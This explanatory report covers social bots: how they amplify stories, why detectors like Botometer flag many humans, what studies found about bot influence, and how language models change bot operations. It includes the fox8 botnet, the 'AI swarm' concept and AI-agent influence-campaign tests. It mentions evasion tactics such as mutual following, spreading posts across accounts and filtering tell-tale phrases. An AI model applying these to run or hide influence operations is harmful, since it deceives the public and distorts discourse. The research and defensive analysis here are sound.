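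An operator can easily make bots follow one another, giving each account several hundred followers in an afternoon so that none looks newly made. Mutual following may also help a bot's reputation score on X, a number from 0 to 100 that Bekavac and Mayer found in the 2025 code. The score is based on PageRank, a method that ranks an account highly when other highly ranked accounts follow it. X lowers the score of accounts that follow many more users than follow them. Bots can avoid this penalty by following each other, which keeps the two counts about equal, but followers with poor reputations add little to the score. In the 2025 version, the score affected the feed only as one of the ranking model's many inputs.

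A network of coordinated accounts can be very active and still have hardly any human audience. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) studied more than 734,000 coordinated Chinese-language accounts, some of them possibly bots, in the Japanese-language part of X. The accounts directed a substantial share of their mentions at users outside the network, but most of the reactions they received came from inside it. Most of their posts prompted no discussion among ordinary users. The study suggests that the accounts may have mentioned each other partly to inflate their engagement figures, which could be profitable even if nobody else was reading.

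### An invented example of a cascade

An example with invented numbers shows when bot reposts matter. Suppose each time a person reposts the mayor story, 150 people see it and 0.5% of them repost it in turn. One repost then leads on average to 150 × 0.005 = 0.75 more, those lead to 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 more, and so on. Each round is smaller than the last, and the total, including the first repost, is 1 + 0.75 + 0.5625 + ... = 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4.

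Now the operator's 1,000 bots repost the story. If only other bots see their reposts, the counter goes up by 1,000, but the cascade reaches no additional people. Using 100,000 bots would raise the counter further without reaching anyone else.

Suppose instead that the reposts bring the story 10,000 extra human views, perhaps because it reaches a trending list or the algorithm starts to recommend it. Of these viewers, 0.5%, or 50, repost it. Each of those reposts eventually leads to three more, making 200 human reposts, which bring about 30,000 more views. The bots have gained the story about 40,000 human views in total, three quarters of them through people who chose to share it.

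If the platform recognises most of the bots and discounts 90% of their effect, the gain might fall to 1,000 extra views. Five people then repost the story, the cascade produces 20 human reposts, and these bring 3,000 further views. This assumes extra views fall in proportion to the discount, which may be wrong. A weaker signal might leave the story just below the place where people stop scrolling, and the operator would gain nothing.

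The results depend even more on how willing people are to share the story. If the bots' reposts make it look so popular that 0.6% of viewers repost it instead of 0.5%, each human repost leads directly to an average of 0.9 more, and those lead to others, for a total of ten including the first.

| Case | Extra human views at first | Human reposts from those views | Human reposts after the cascade | Further human views |
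|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only bots see the bots' reposts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bots win extra views | 10,000 | 50 | 200 | 30,000 |
| Platform discounts 90% of the effect | 1,000 | 5 | 20 | 3,000 |
| Duller story, 0.4% repost | 10,000 | 40 | 100 | 15,000 |
| Social proof raises the rate to 0.6% | 10,000 | 60 | 600 | 90,000 |

Real cascades end sooner than this calculation predicts, because people's followers overlap and interest in a story fades. The calculation also works only if each repost leads to fewer than one other on average, since otherwise the total would grow without limit. But it shows why a small change in how readers respond can matter more than a large change in the number of bots.

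### Infiltration and flooding

An operator could try to win more human views by posting more, making the posts more tempting, or getting more people to follow his bots. Truong, Lou and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics*, compared these approaches in a simulation, because data on real operations are hard to collect and testing the approaches on a real community would be unethical.

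One model simulates how messages spread through a network taken from real data. Each simulated account has a limited feed and reposts some of what appears there. Fake accounts add low-quality messages, and the model measures how this affects the quality of the content in circulation. The fake accounts can use three tactics. Infiltration gets real accounts to follow them, deception makes their low-quality messages more appealing, and flooding increases the number of those messages.

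Infiltration was the tactic most likely to make low-quality content go viral. Flooding the network with poor but appealing content made the harm worse. Hubs, the few accounts with very many connections, made the community more vulnerable. Fake accounts did less harm when they concentrated on particular targets, even influential users, than when they didn't, probably because bots that concentrate on a few people miss the chance to reach many others, any of whom might start a cascade.

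Infiltration should matter more than volume, at least for direct delivery, because a botnet's human audience depends on the number of bots multiplied by the number of people who follow each one. If no people follow the bots, ten times as many bots still reach nobody. Fifty bots with 200 human followers each could deliver the mayor story to as many as 10,000 people, the number of extra views in the example. This also explains why flooding adds to the harm of infiltration but achieves little without it.

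X's published code also limits how much an operator gains by posting in volume. It removes duplicates, so a story that appears 40 times among the posts considered for a viewer's feed isn't shown to her 40 times. It also lowers the scores of an author's posts after the first. According to JOPR, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, down to a minimum of 25%. An operator can avoid this reduction by spreading his posts over more accounts, but each new account starts without human followers.

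X also raises the weight on a predicted reply to an author's original posts from 5 to 20 when the viewer and the author follow each other. A bot that persuades a person to follow it back can gain an advantage in that person's feed, if the model predicts that the person is likely to reply. Two bots that follow each other gain this advantage only in each other's feeds, which no person reads.

The simulation doesn't show how these tactics compare on X or any other platform today. An operator who could get a post to trend or be recommended through volume alone wouldn't need human followers at first. *CoSimRec* (2026) proposes a way to study this with a simulated recommender that responds to engagement over many rounds. Its simulated users include ordinary people, opinion leaders and coordinated accounts, and researchers can vary how many coordinated accounts there are, how closely they synchronise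 and how well they disguise their content. The important outcomes are whether that content reaches users who aren't bots and whether they engage with it.

Infiltration can also make a post more visible even if a platform ignores every repost by a bot, because real users follow convincing bots and share their posts. The platform can't discount these users' reposts as fake engagement, though it can still remove the bot or the post.

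## How many bots are there, and how much have they amplified?

Researchers don't know exactly how many bots are on a real platform, because deceptive bots aren't labeled and platforms share little of what they know about them. Most published figures on how common bots are and how much content they spread come from software that uses an account's public activity to estimate whether it is automated.

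### How researchers detect scripted bots

The simplest bot detector is a rule, such as one from the Oxford Internet Institute that treats 50 tweets a day as a sign of automation. This kind of rule wrongly flags reporters on a busy day and misses fake followers that never post.

Most academic studies have instead used a supervised classifier, a program that learns to tell bots from humans using accounts already labeled as one or the other. Botometer, which a group at Indiana University built for Twitter and originally called BotOrNot, was by far the most popular. It described each account with more than 1,000 numbers, called features. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) quotes the developers' list of six kinds: profile, friends, network, timing, content and language, and sentiment. The features included the length of the screen name, whether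 the account still had the default picture, and how many nouns, verbs and adjectives its tweets contained. A default picture is weak evidence of a bot by itself, but stronger if the account is a week old and posts every ten minutes through the night.

Botometer fed these features to a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each run a series of tests on the account and then vote "bot" or "human". In the early versions, the account's score was the share of trees that voted "bot". Many users mistook a score of 0.6 for a 60% chance that the account was a bot. The developers say in *Social Bots* that they later switched to displaying scores from zero to five because of this confusion.

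To count bots, a researcher also has to choose a threshold and call every account that scores above it a bot. Many studies used 0.5. *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024) used 0.65, because mistaking people for bots would have damaged its results more than missing some bots. Other studies have used thresholds as low as 0.43 or as high as 0.76. Each choice may be reasonable for its own study, but different thresholds give different counts for the same accounts.

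The quality of the training examples matters at least as much. By 2019, Botometer's public training data contained 57,155 accounts labelled as bots and 30,853 labelled as human. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) point out that the largest group of "bots" consisted of spam and promotional accounts from 2009 and 2010. The team that collected them called them "content polluters" and did not claim they were automated. Other accounts were labelled as bots because they had joined "follow trains", in which human activists follow one another to gain followers quickly.

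A classifier is also most reliable on accounts like those it was trained on. Researchers often measure accuracy with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Early versions of Botometer reached 0.90 to 0.94. But when its developers trained classifiers on one collection of accounts and tested them on another, many did much worse.

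### Why most flagged accounts can be human

Even an accurate bot detector can flag more humans than bots. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, 5% of which are bots, and a detector catches 90% of the bots but wrongly flags 5% of the humans. It flags 45,000 of the 50,000 bots and 47,500 of the 950,000 humans, so 51% of the 92,500 flagged accounts are human.

These people are false positives, human accounts that a detector wrongly labels as bots. There are so many because there are 19 humans for every bot, so a small error rate among humans produces more flags than a high success rate among bots. The problem is worse when bots are rarer:

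| True share of bots | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Share the detector reports | Humans among flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50,000 | 5.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 5.9% | 85% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 47,500 | 9.3% | 51% |
| 20% | 180,000 | 40,000 | 22.0% | 18% |

On a platform with no bots at all, this detector would still report that 5% of accounts were bots.

A researcher who knows the detector's error rates can correct the total. If f is the share of accounts flagged, t the share of bots caught and e the share of humans wrongly flagged, the true share of bots is (f − e) / (t − e). In the 5% example, this gives the correct share: (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05. But the correction doesn't show which of the flagged accounts are people, and it fails if the error rates are wrong. If the detector flags 10% of humans on this platform, perhaps because they write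 in a language it handles badly, it will flag 140,000 accounts. A researcher who still assumes 5% will then calculate that 10.6% of accounts are bots, about twice the real figure.

Botometer's developers tried to account for the rarity of bots by adding a second score, the "complete automation probability", which is calculated from a starting assumption that 15% of accounts are bots. Gallwitz and Kreil object that this is circular when the aim is to find out how many bots there are. The 15% figure came from an earlier version of Botometer, and nobody had checked those results by hand.

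### What happened when researchers checked

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer mostly on accounts that anyone could classify. The human accounts included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and most of the bots were self-declared. They also used a labelled collection of accounts from Botometer's developers. They collected scores for all these accounts every day for three months in 2019 and could analyse 4,134 of them.

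Botometer separated US politicians from bots well, with an AUC of 0.93, but its AUC was only 0.76 for German politicians and German-language bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, and applied a strict score threshold of 0.76 from an earlier German study. Across all the accounts, 41% of those flagged as bots were human, and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots. When the only humans in the sample were German politicians, 76% of the flagged accounts were human, and Botometer missed about 90% of the bots.

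The two kinds of error can partly cancel out in a total, so even a low count of bots can include many people flagged by mistake. By the first set of figures, a researcher with 100,000 accounts, 15,000 of them bots, would flag about 5,100. She would report that about 5% were bots, a third of the true share, and two in five of the accounts she flagged would be people.

The scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the bots in the main collection crossed the threshold at least once, compared with only 0.6% of the US politicians. A study that collected its scores on a Monday could have identified different bots from one that collected them on a Thursday.

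Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians might have automated part of their activity. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians above the threshold and found one such case, a woman whose Facebook posts also appeared automatically on Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive. The developers had also released a new version, which Rauchfleisch and Kaiser agree was better, but they think it still had problems with other languages and changing scores. The developers have conceded much of the general criticism. Their website advised against sorting accounts with an arbitrary threshold, and *Social Bots* acknowledges that accuracy falls when accounts use other languages or behave in new ways. The developers attribute this to a shortage of representative examples and suggest also looking for groups of coordinated accounts.

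Gallwitz and Kreil go much further and argue that researchers using Botometer have mostly studied its mistakes. They found that in April 2018 it classified 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots at the usual threshold. A year later this had fallen to 0.4%, possibly because the developers had added those accounts to its training data, labelled as human. If so, that may also explain why Rauchfleisch and Kaiser got such good results for US politicians that spring. Botometer still classified 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of staff at the German news agency dpa as bots, and it classified 61% of the bots in a public catalogue as human.

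Gallwitz and Kreil also checked flagged accounts from real studies. One study had estimated that 9.9% of the followers of seven German parties were bots during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the method in 2019 with the same threshold, they got 51.8%. They inspected 109 of the flagged accounts, spread evenly through the list, and judged none of them to be a bot. More than 20% had tweeted only once, which was enough to give a new account a bot score close to the maximum. One belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account.

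The other list came from a study of vaccine tweets that counted 197,971 bots among about 5.1 million accounts. Of the 121 accounts Gallwitz and Kreil could inspect, 116 belonged to people or organisations and showed no sign of automation. They included a paediatrician in California and a former World Health Organization director. At least two users were listed because they had retweeted an appeal for a blood donor for a sick golden retriever, and the appeal happened to mention vaccinations. The other five accounts used some automation, for example to post job openings, but none was trying to spread claims against vaccines.

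These checks show that many published counts are unreliable, but they don't rule out bots. Gallwitz and Kreil's best guess for the German parties is zero, but finding none among 109 flagged accounts is statistically compatible with more than 7,000 in the full list of 270,572. They also required a social bot to pose as a person and manipulate opinion, whereas under the broader definition used here, the five partly automated accounts are bots. Another 11 accounts in the vaccine sample had disappeared before anyone could inspect them, and some may have been bots that Twitter had removed. A well-made bot may also fool a person reading its tweets, though few scripted bots of that period were likely to go undetected in a close reading.

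### What current counts measure

Ng and Carley made one of the largest counts of bots. They used about 5 billion tweets from some 200 million Twitter users who had posted about seven events between 2018 and 2021, including elections in Asia and North America, the coronavirus pandemic and two superhero films. The classifier BotHunter labelled about 20% of the users as bots on average, and 43% in the data on the 2020 US election. When researchers applied BotHunter to data from 2023 to 2025, it again labelled about 20% of users as bots.

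This figure is a share of the accounts that posted about those events, not of all Twitter accounts. It excludes people who only read, and bots that push a political topic are especially likely to be counted. Ng and Carley note that their figure agrees with Elon Musk's 2022 statement that at least 20% of Twitter's users were bots. But Musk was talking about the whole platform, so the agreement doesn't confirm either number.

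The 20% also depends on BotHunter's error rates. If it caught 90% of bots and wrongly flagged 5% of humans, the true share would be 17.6%, or 6.7% if it wrongly flagged 15% of humans. The stable result for 2023 to 2025 is also hard to interpret because a classifier finds accounts that resemble older bots and may miss some that use language models.

Other well-known figures measure different things again:

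| What the researchers counted | Tool and threshold | Share classified as bots |
|---|---|---|
| Active Twitter accounts, 2017 estimate | Botometer | 9–15% |
| Followers of seven German parties, 2017 | Botometer, 0.76 | 9.9% |
| Followers of the same parties, 2019 | Botometer, 0.76 | 51.8% |
| Accounts that tweeted about vaccines, 2017–2019 | Botometer, 0.5 | 3.8% |
| Users posting about seven events, 2018–2021 | BotHunter, 0.70 | About 20% |
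| Users posting about the 2020 US election | BotHunter, 0.70 | 43% |
| Tweets linking to popular websites, 2018 report | Botometer, 0.43 | Two thirds of tweets |

The last figure, from Pew Research Center, is a share of tweets rather than accounts. If 10 bots post 20 links each and 90 people post one each, the bots are 10% of the accounts but post 69% of the links. Many of the bots behind Pew's figure may also have been harmless, since news organisations often post links to their own articles automatically.

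Meta publishes estimates of how many of Facebook's monthly active users are fake accounts. These estimates can't be compared directly with bot counts, because a fake account is one that has a false identity or breaks Meta's rules on what an account may represent, whether or not software runs it. They also cover only active accounts. Meta blocks or removes many other fake accounts soon after they are created, so the number it removes in a quarter doesn't measure how many its users encounter.

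Bots' share of web traffic has even less to do with social media accounts, because it includes crawlers. If 99 people each load 100 pages of a site and one search engine's crawler loads 10,000, bots produce just over half the traffic, even though every account on the site belongs to a person. Conversely, a thousand fake followers that each log in once a month would hardly affect traffic, even on a site where most of the accounts were fake.

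Better counts of accounts on X are now hard to make. *Social Bots* reports that many research projects stopped or paused after the company ended free access to its data in 2023. Ng and Carley calculate that collecting the tweets they studied again through a $5,000-a-month plan would cost $25 million and take 416 years. Restricted access is partly why the best-known studies of what bots amplify use data from 2018 or earlier.

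### Three studies of amplification

In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) investigated who was spreading links to unreliable websites around the 2016 US election. They collected every public tweet from mid-May 2016 to the end of March 2017 that linked to articles from 120 sites that news and fact-checking organisations had listed as sources of false or misleading stories. The collection contained about 13.6 million tweets linking to about 390,000 articles.

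In a random sample of the accounts that had shared at least one link, Botometer classified 6% as bots at a threshold of 0.5. These accounts posted 31% of all tweets linking to the unreliable sites. Among the 961 accounts that spread the most links, 33% were likely bots. Likely bots were especially common among the accounts that shared an article within seconds of its first appearance. They also tended to mention people with large followings, and one account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets that all linked to the same false claim about illegal votes. People retweeted articles from likely bots about as often as articles from humans.

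Shao and colleagues conclude that bots helped these articles go viral. The early timing fits an operator trying to start a cascade, but it also fits a website's automated feed that posts each new article as soon as it comes out. The data also can't show how many people would have found the articles without the bots. Botometer makes errors, and with only 6% of accounts labeled as bots, false positives could make up much of that group. Shao and colleagues did check that accounts weren't getting higher scores simply for being more active, and their conclusions held at other thresholds.

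They also tested how removing accounts from the network one at a time would affect the retweets. Removing the most influential accounts reduced the spread most, and those accounts were unlikely to be bots. Removing the accounts with the highest bot scores was the second-best way to reduce the number of articles in circulation.

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) compared how true and false stories spread on Twitter from its start in 2006 until 2017. The study covered stories that six fact-checking organisations had ruled on. About 3 million people had tweeted them, in about 126,000 cascades, each made up of an original tweet and its retweets. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after allowing for differences in the original posters' followers, activity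 and account age.

Vosoughi and colleagues tested whether bots explained why false news travelled farther and faster than true news. They removed the accounts that a bot detector had identified and ran the analysis again, and the difference remained. Including the bots sped up both kinds of news by roughly the same amount. The results also held when they used a second detector and changed the threshold. They conclude that people, more than bots, account for the difference, and suggest that novelty is part of the reason, because the false stories were less like what users had recently seen.

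González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, studied who received attention. They collected tweets from about 880,000 users about the 2018 Yellow Vests protests in France, and from about 630,000 users about the 2017 Catalan independence referendum. Their own classifier labelled about four in ten accounts as unverified bots. Another group, less than 1% of accounts, also behaved like bots but had Twitter's verification badge, and included news organisations, journalists and public figures.

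The verified accounts received far more retweets than would be expected from their numbers. Unverified bots retweeted more than expected, but they received only slightly more retweets than ordinary people once the researchers allowed for followers and activity. González-Bailón and De Domenico also used web-tracking data to test whether bots explained why some news outlets did better on Twitter than on the web. Those outlets also received more retweets from people, so bots did not explain the difference.

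Four in ten is a very high share, and the classifier tended to flag journalists and public figures, which suggests that it may have flagged many ordinary users too. If so, the "bot" group contained many people, which would make bots and people look more alike than they were. Such errors wouldn't change the finding that verified accounts received much more attention than either group.

### Why the results differ

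The studies appear to disagree about whether bots matter because they measured different things. Suppose a false story gets 1,000 retweets from people and 300 from bots, while a true story gets 500 from people and 150 from bots. With or without the bots, the false story has twice as many retweets as the true one, so by Vosoughi and colleagues' method, bots don't explain the difference. Yet bots produced 23% of each story's retweets, which would count as a large contribution by Shao and colleagues' method.

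Shao and colleagues argue that their results don't contradict those of Vosoughi and colleagues, partly because the latter considered only stories that fact-checkers had examined. Most articles from unreliable sites are never fact-checked, and bots might matter more for those. Their other reason is that the comparison of true and false news overlooked bots that reshare links first posted by people. This reason seems weaker, because Vosoughi and colleagues say they removed all the bots they found, not only those that started cascades.

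González-Bailón and De Domenico's results are compatible with both. A bot can post hundreds of links and receive few retweets, so bots may produce a large share of the posts on a subject but get a small share of the attention. None of the three studies measured how often people saw a bot's post, or how bot reposts affected the ranking of posts, through which bots with no followers of their own could reach strangers. González-Bailón and De Domenico say that bots may be more successful at manipulating rankings or taking over hashtags than at getting retweets.

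Newer work gives more detail on what bots do than on how far their posts travel. Ng and Carley found that likely bots retweeted more than people did, while people replied and quoted more. On average, 90% of the accounts that a likely bot interacted with were human. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, the 2026 study of Chinese-language accounts on X, found that most reactions to a coordinated network came from inside it. The two findings are compatible because Ng and Carley's figure includes people whom a bot mentioned but who never answered.

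### From exposure to persuasion

A bot's post may reach someone without changing her mind. The best evidence on this from the 2016 US election concerns accounts run largely by people, the paid trolls of Russia's Internet Research Agency. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) used surveys of 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account names. These people answered questions in April 2016 and again just before the election, and afterwards reported how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion tweets from all the accounts these people followed and looked for posts by accounts that Twitter had linked to Russia.

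An estimated 32 million American Twitter users could have seen at least one post from the Russian accounts in the eight months before the election. But 1% of the people in the study accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average person had about four Russian posts a day in their timeline, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, though the typical person had no Russian posts. Most exposure came through retweets by ordinary accounts rather than from following the Russian accounts.

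The posts also appeared mainly in the timelines of people who probably didn't need persuading. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many in their timelines as Democrats or independents. Eady and colleagues compared each person's answers before and after the campaign and found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in opinion on eight issues, in how far apart the candidates seemed, or in voting. They estimated a shift in the vote of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him.

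The estimate applies to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, a shift of 0.78 points among them, the top of the interval, would have moved the total by only about 0.16 points. That smaller figure should be compared with Trump's margins in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which were each less than 0.8 points.

The study could still have missed some effects. It measured which posts appeared in people's timelines, not which ones they read, and it covered only Twitter. It did not assign exposure at random, so people who saw many Russian posts may have differed from the others in ways that hid an effect. Most exposure was among committed Republicans, so the results are weak evidence of how the same posts would have affected undecided voters.

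A comparison between more and less exposed people also can't detect an effect on everyone. If journalists reported a false story from a Russian account on television, people who had never seen the original post might have believed it too. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have come from the belief that it had succeeded, which gave Americans a reason to distrust the election result.

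## What can a bot do with a language model that a script could not?

The bots that researchers studied around the 2016 US election could repost a story thousands of times, but few could answer a question about it. Suppose one of the operator's accounts posts the story about the mayor's bribe, and a stranger replies that she works at city hall, has heard nothing about this and wants to know where it comes from.

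Suppose a woman replies to a bot's post of a news story about the mayor and mentions that she works for the city. A scripted bot can't use most of what she wrote. Its program might find the word "mayor" in her reply and send the matching template, such as "Share this before they delete it!" If she complains that this doesn't answer her question, the bot sends the same line again or doesn't reply. An LLM-driven bot passes her reply and the posts above it to a language model, which might produce a response that includes the name of the newspaper that ran the story and a question about which department she works in. If the program didn't supply the newspaper's name, the model may make one up. Either way, she gets a response to what she said, and she may write back.

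### What the model adds

In an LLM-driven bot, ordinary software still logs in, fetches posts and publishes the model's output. Each time the bot is due to act, the software sends the model a text containing the operator's instructions, some notes and the conversation so far. The model normally keeps nothing between requests, so the software has to resend everything that makes the account seem like one continuous person.

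Part of that text is usually a persona, the invented identity, biography and manner that the account presents. For *Sleeper Social Bots* (2024), Doshi, Novacic and colleagues gave each bot a 100-word description of a fictional character so that it could answer personal questions consistently. The bots used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and ran on a private server of Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter. A scripted bot can have a biography too, but if its profile says it is a nurse and someone asks which shift it works, it can answer only if its programmer anticipated the question.

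The software can also save details from past conversations. If an account posing as a nurse tells someone in March that she has two sons, the software can store that and include it in the model's prompt when the same person writes again in June. Otherwise the model might say she has a daughter instead.

The model can also word every post differently. A scripted bot could swap words in a template, but three gaps with five options each give only 125 sentences. A botnet that sent 20,000 replies a day would use each sentence an average of 160 times, and a search for the fixed words between the gaps would find them all. Doshi and colleagues gave their bots five false claims about an invented California ballot measure on children's social media accounts. One claim was that the measure would force companies to share minors' data with the government. A bot called Charlie worked this into a general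 complaint about privacy and freedom on social media.

Operators no longer need to write the language their bots post in. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably from China, whose operators wrote their requests in Chinese and asked for posts in both English and Chinese. But a bot that writes faultless Bengali still has no information about recent local events, such as a bridge closure, unless its software also fetches the local news.

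With the right software, the model can choose what the bot does as well as what it writes. It can also adjust to feedback. Within a conversation, it can answer a person's objection because the objection is part of the text it receives. Across many conversations, the software can record which posts drew replies and include the results in later requests to the model. A script could also use feedback, by dropping a template that nobody liked, but it could only choose among lines that someone had already written.

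### From writing posts to running a campaign

A bot may have only some of these abilities. In the simplest arrangement, the model only writes text, and a person or a script decides when to post and whom to answer. OpenAI's example from June 2026 fits this description, at least in the model's role.

A model that also chooses actions needs a list of permitted actions and regular updates from the platform. In the Mastodon experiment, each bot fetched about 30 recent posts and any notifications, and dealt with the notifications first. The model then reviewed the earlier conversation before it posted, replied, liked something or followed someone. If it had nothing to add, the bot went back to checking for new posts. The experiment ran on a closed server, but the method is not unusual, and the agents on Chirper also choose from a list of actions.

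In the most automated arrangement, AI agents would run most of a campaign. They would create personas, decide which groups to approach, divide the work among accounts and change the plan when a platform removed some of the accounts. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tests for this with simulated social media tools, including moderation that obstructs the campaign. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarises the results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Anthropic used a version with less training to refuse harmful requests, to measure what the model could do. The two tasks were to discourage people from voting for a candidate and to inflame divisions within a country. Mythos Preview met on average 59.5% of 70 success criteria on the first task and 42.1% on the second. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, met 54.4% and 33.7%.

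Anthropic concluded that the model still needed substantial human direction for most operational steps, so a score of 59.5% doesn't mean that it could run 59.5% of a real campaign alone. Anthropic also concluded that the model was not good enough at managing personas and networks or at coordinating the delivery of posts, which are the parts that matter most for a large botnet. The result is already old for this field, and Anthropic has since run the test on Claude Mythos 5.1.

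Real operators have automated much of the work without reaching this point. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one person in Bangladesh whose program requested invented news from Claude in fixed batches of 15 headlines and three full stories. Another script queued the resulting videos on YouTube. The operation needed little supervision, but it followed a fixed routine like a scripted bot's, with a language model writing the text.

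### The fox8 botnet

The best-documented early botnet that used a language model was discovered because its operator forgot to check what the model wrote. ChatGPT often refused forbidden requests with a standard message that began "As an AI language model", and the bots posted some of these refusals on Twitter.

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched for the phrase "as an ai language model" in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 of these accounts, 76 probably belonged to people who were sharing or discussing ChatGPT's answers. Some of the others repeatedly linked to the same three websites, including fox8.news, an imitation of a real news outlet. Yang and Menczer found 1,140 accounts in their results that linked to at least one of the three sites, and named the group "fox8".

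The websites' addresses were all registered on 8 or 9 February 2023, and the sites shared an internet server. They copied articles from publications such as Vox and Forbes and prompted visitors to install suspicious software. Only about 3% of the bots' tweets linked to these sites. The hashtags the bots used most and the accounts they promoted were mostly about cryptocurrency.

Individually, the accounts looked fairly normal. Most were more than seven years old. On average, each had 74 followers, followed 140 accounts and had tweeted about 150 times. Many occasionally posted selfies that the operator had stolen from Instagram and other sites. Their activity was a mixture of original tweets (26%), replies (36%) and retweets or quotes (38%). Most of the bots stayed close to this mixture, while human accounts varied much more. Yang and Menczer suspect that a single program with some randomness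 scheduled them all. In fox8, ChatGPT only wrote the text, which is the simplest arrangement.

The pattern was clearer in the connections between the accounts. Each bot followed about 13 of the others, and that number varied too little from bot to bot to look natural. The bots also replied to and retweeted one another, and sometimes two of them held a conversation. Two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to be linked by a reply as two other accounts that had used the same phrase about AI. The bots also followed accounts outside the botnet and liked and answered their posts.

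Yang and Menczer sorted 1,205 of the self-revealing tweets by what had gone wrong. In 81%, ChatGPT had refused to write something harmful, hateful or negative. Harmless requests seldom left such a trace because ChatGPT rarely refuses them, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the botnet's output was meant to be hateful. Another 12% came from requests that ChatGPT couldn't carry out, such as looking up a tweet in order to answer it. In those cases the operator's software hadn't given the model the post it was supposed to reply to, so the bot had no more information to work with than a script would.

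#### How the detectors did

Botometer caught almost none of the fox8 accounts at a threshold of 2.5 on its five-point scale. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT existed, on bots whose profiles and habits made them easier to identify. Yang and Menczer say that even experts had trouble judging a fox8 account in isolation.

They also tried two programs designed to recognise AI-written text. GPTZero gave scores near zero even to the tweets in which ChatGPT identified itself. OpenAI's own detector did better with single tweets. By averaging its scores for each account, Yang and Menczer could separate the 1,140 bots from 1,140 human accounts reasonably well. They reached an F1 score of 0.84. (F1 combines the share of bots a detector catches with the share of its accusations that are right, and a perfect score is 1.)

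The same threshold labelled 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts as bots. The researchers inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious, none of which they could definitely tie to a language model. The detector judged short texts poorly, scoring both "thank you" and "amen" above 60. This was the false-positive problem again, which the first test had hidden by using as many bots as humans. Newer detectors use other methods, but fox8 was exposed mainly through shared links and its operators' carelessness.

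#### How much influence it had

It is unclear how many people fox8 reached. In an article that Stuff carried in February 2026, Menczer wrote that the bots had tricked the recommendation algorithm into showing their posts more widely and had gained significant numbers of followers and influence. The original study doesn't support such a strong claim, because it didn't measure views or test what the algorithm did. About 14 of each bot's 74 followers were other fox8 bots, which leaves 60 that may or may not have been people. Together, the 1,140 accounts therefore had at most about 69,000 followers from outside the group, many of whom probably followed more than one bot.

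The study also couldn't determine how much of the botnet's text came from ChatGPT, and it describes only a botnet whose operators made an elementary mistake. They could have hidden the accounts from this search by blocking any post that contained the phrase "language model". Yang and Menczer think fox8 was one of many such botnets. They may be right, but their search could find only careless operators, so it can't show how many careful ones there are.

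### AI swarms

Schroeder, Menczer and their co-authors think language models will lead to something more capable than fox8. In their January 2026 article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that meets five conditions:

- The agents keep lasting identities and memories.
- They coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content.
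- They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's responses.
- They need little human oversight.
- They can work across several platforms.

Fox8 wouldn't qualify. Its many accounts had a common purpose, but they followed set rules, and nothing in the study suggests that they remembered earlier conversations or adapted to results.

The article also lists five advances that would make swarms useful for influence operations. It says that it separates documented trends from projections, but its wording moves quickly between "can", "could" and "may". The evidence for each is quite different:

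| Claimed advance | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination in real time, with less central command | Projected | One operator can already manage about 1,000 accounts, but through a central system |
| Mapping communities and infiltrating them | Shown in simulation | Fake accounts that win human followers spread more low-quality content in a model |
| Imitating people well enough to evade detectors | Partly documented | Fox8 got past Botometer, but its links and mutual following still exposed it |
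| Improving messages automatically | Projected, with some simulations | Simulated bots can learn when to act |
| Staying active around the clock for long periods | Documented for activity, projected for its effects | Scripts have always been able to do this; nobody has measured a gradual change in a community's culture |

The second row is based on the simulation by Truong and colleagues, in which infiltration did more harm than flooding. The simulation shows why human followers would be valuable to a botnet, but its fake accounts didn't use language models, so it doesn't show how easily a language model could win those followers.

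For the fourth row, *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies in which simulated bots learn by trial and error when to interact and how to avoid detection. Schroeder and colleagues go further and suggest that a swarm might run "millions of micro-A/B tests". In an A/B test, an operator shows two versions of a message to different people and keeps the one that does better. Schroeder and colleagues were more cautious about the timing in an earlier version of the article, where they expected humans to keep steering swarms in the near term, with the agents making only limited adjustments.

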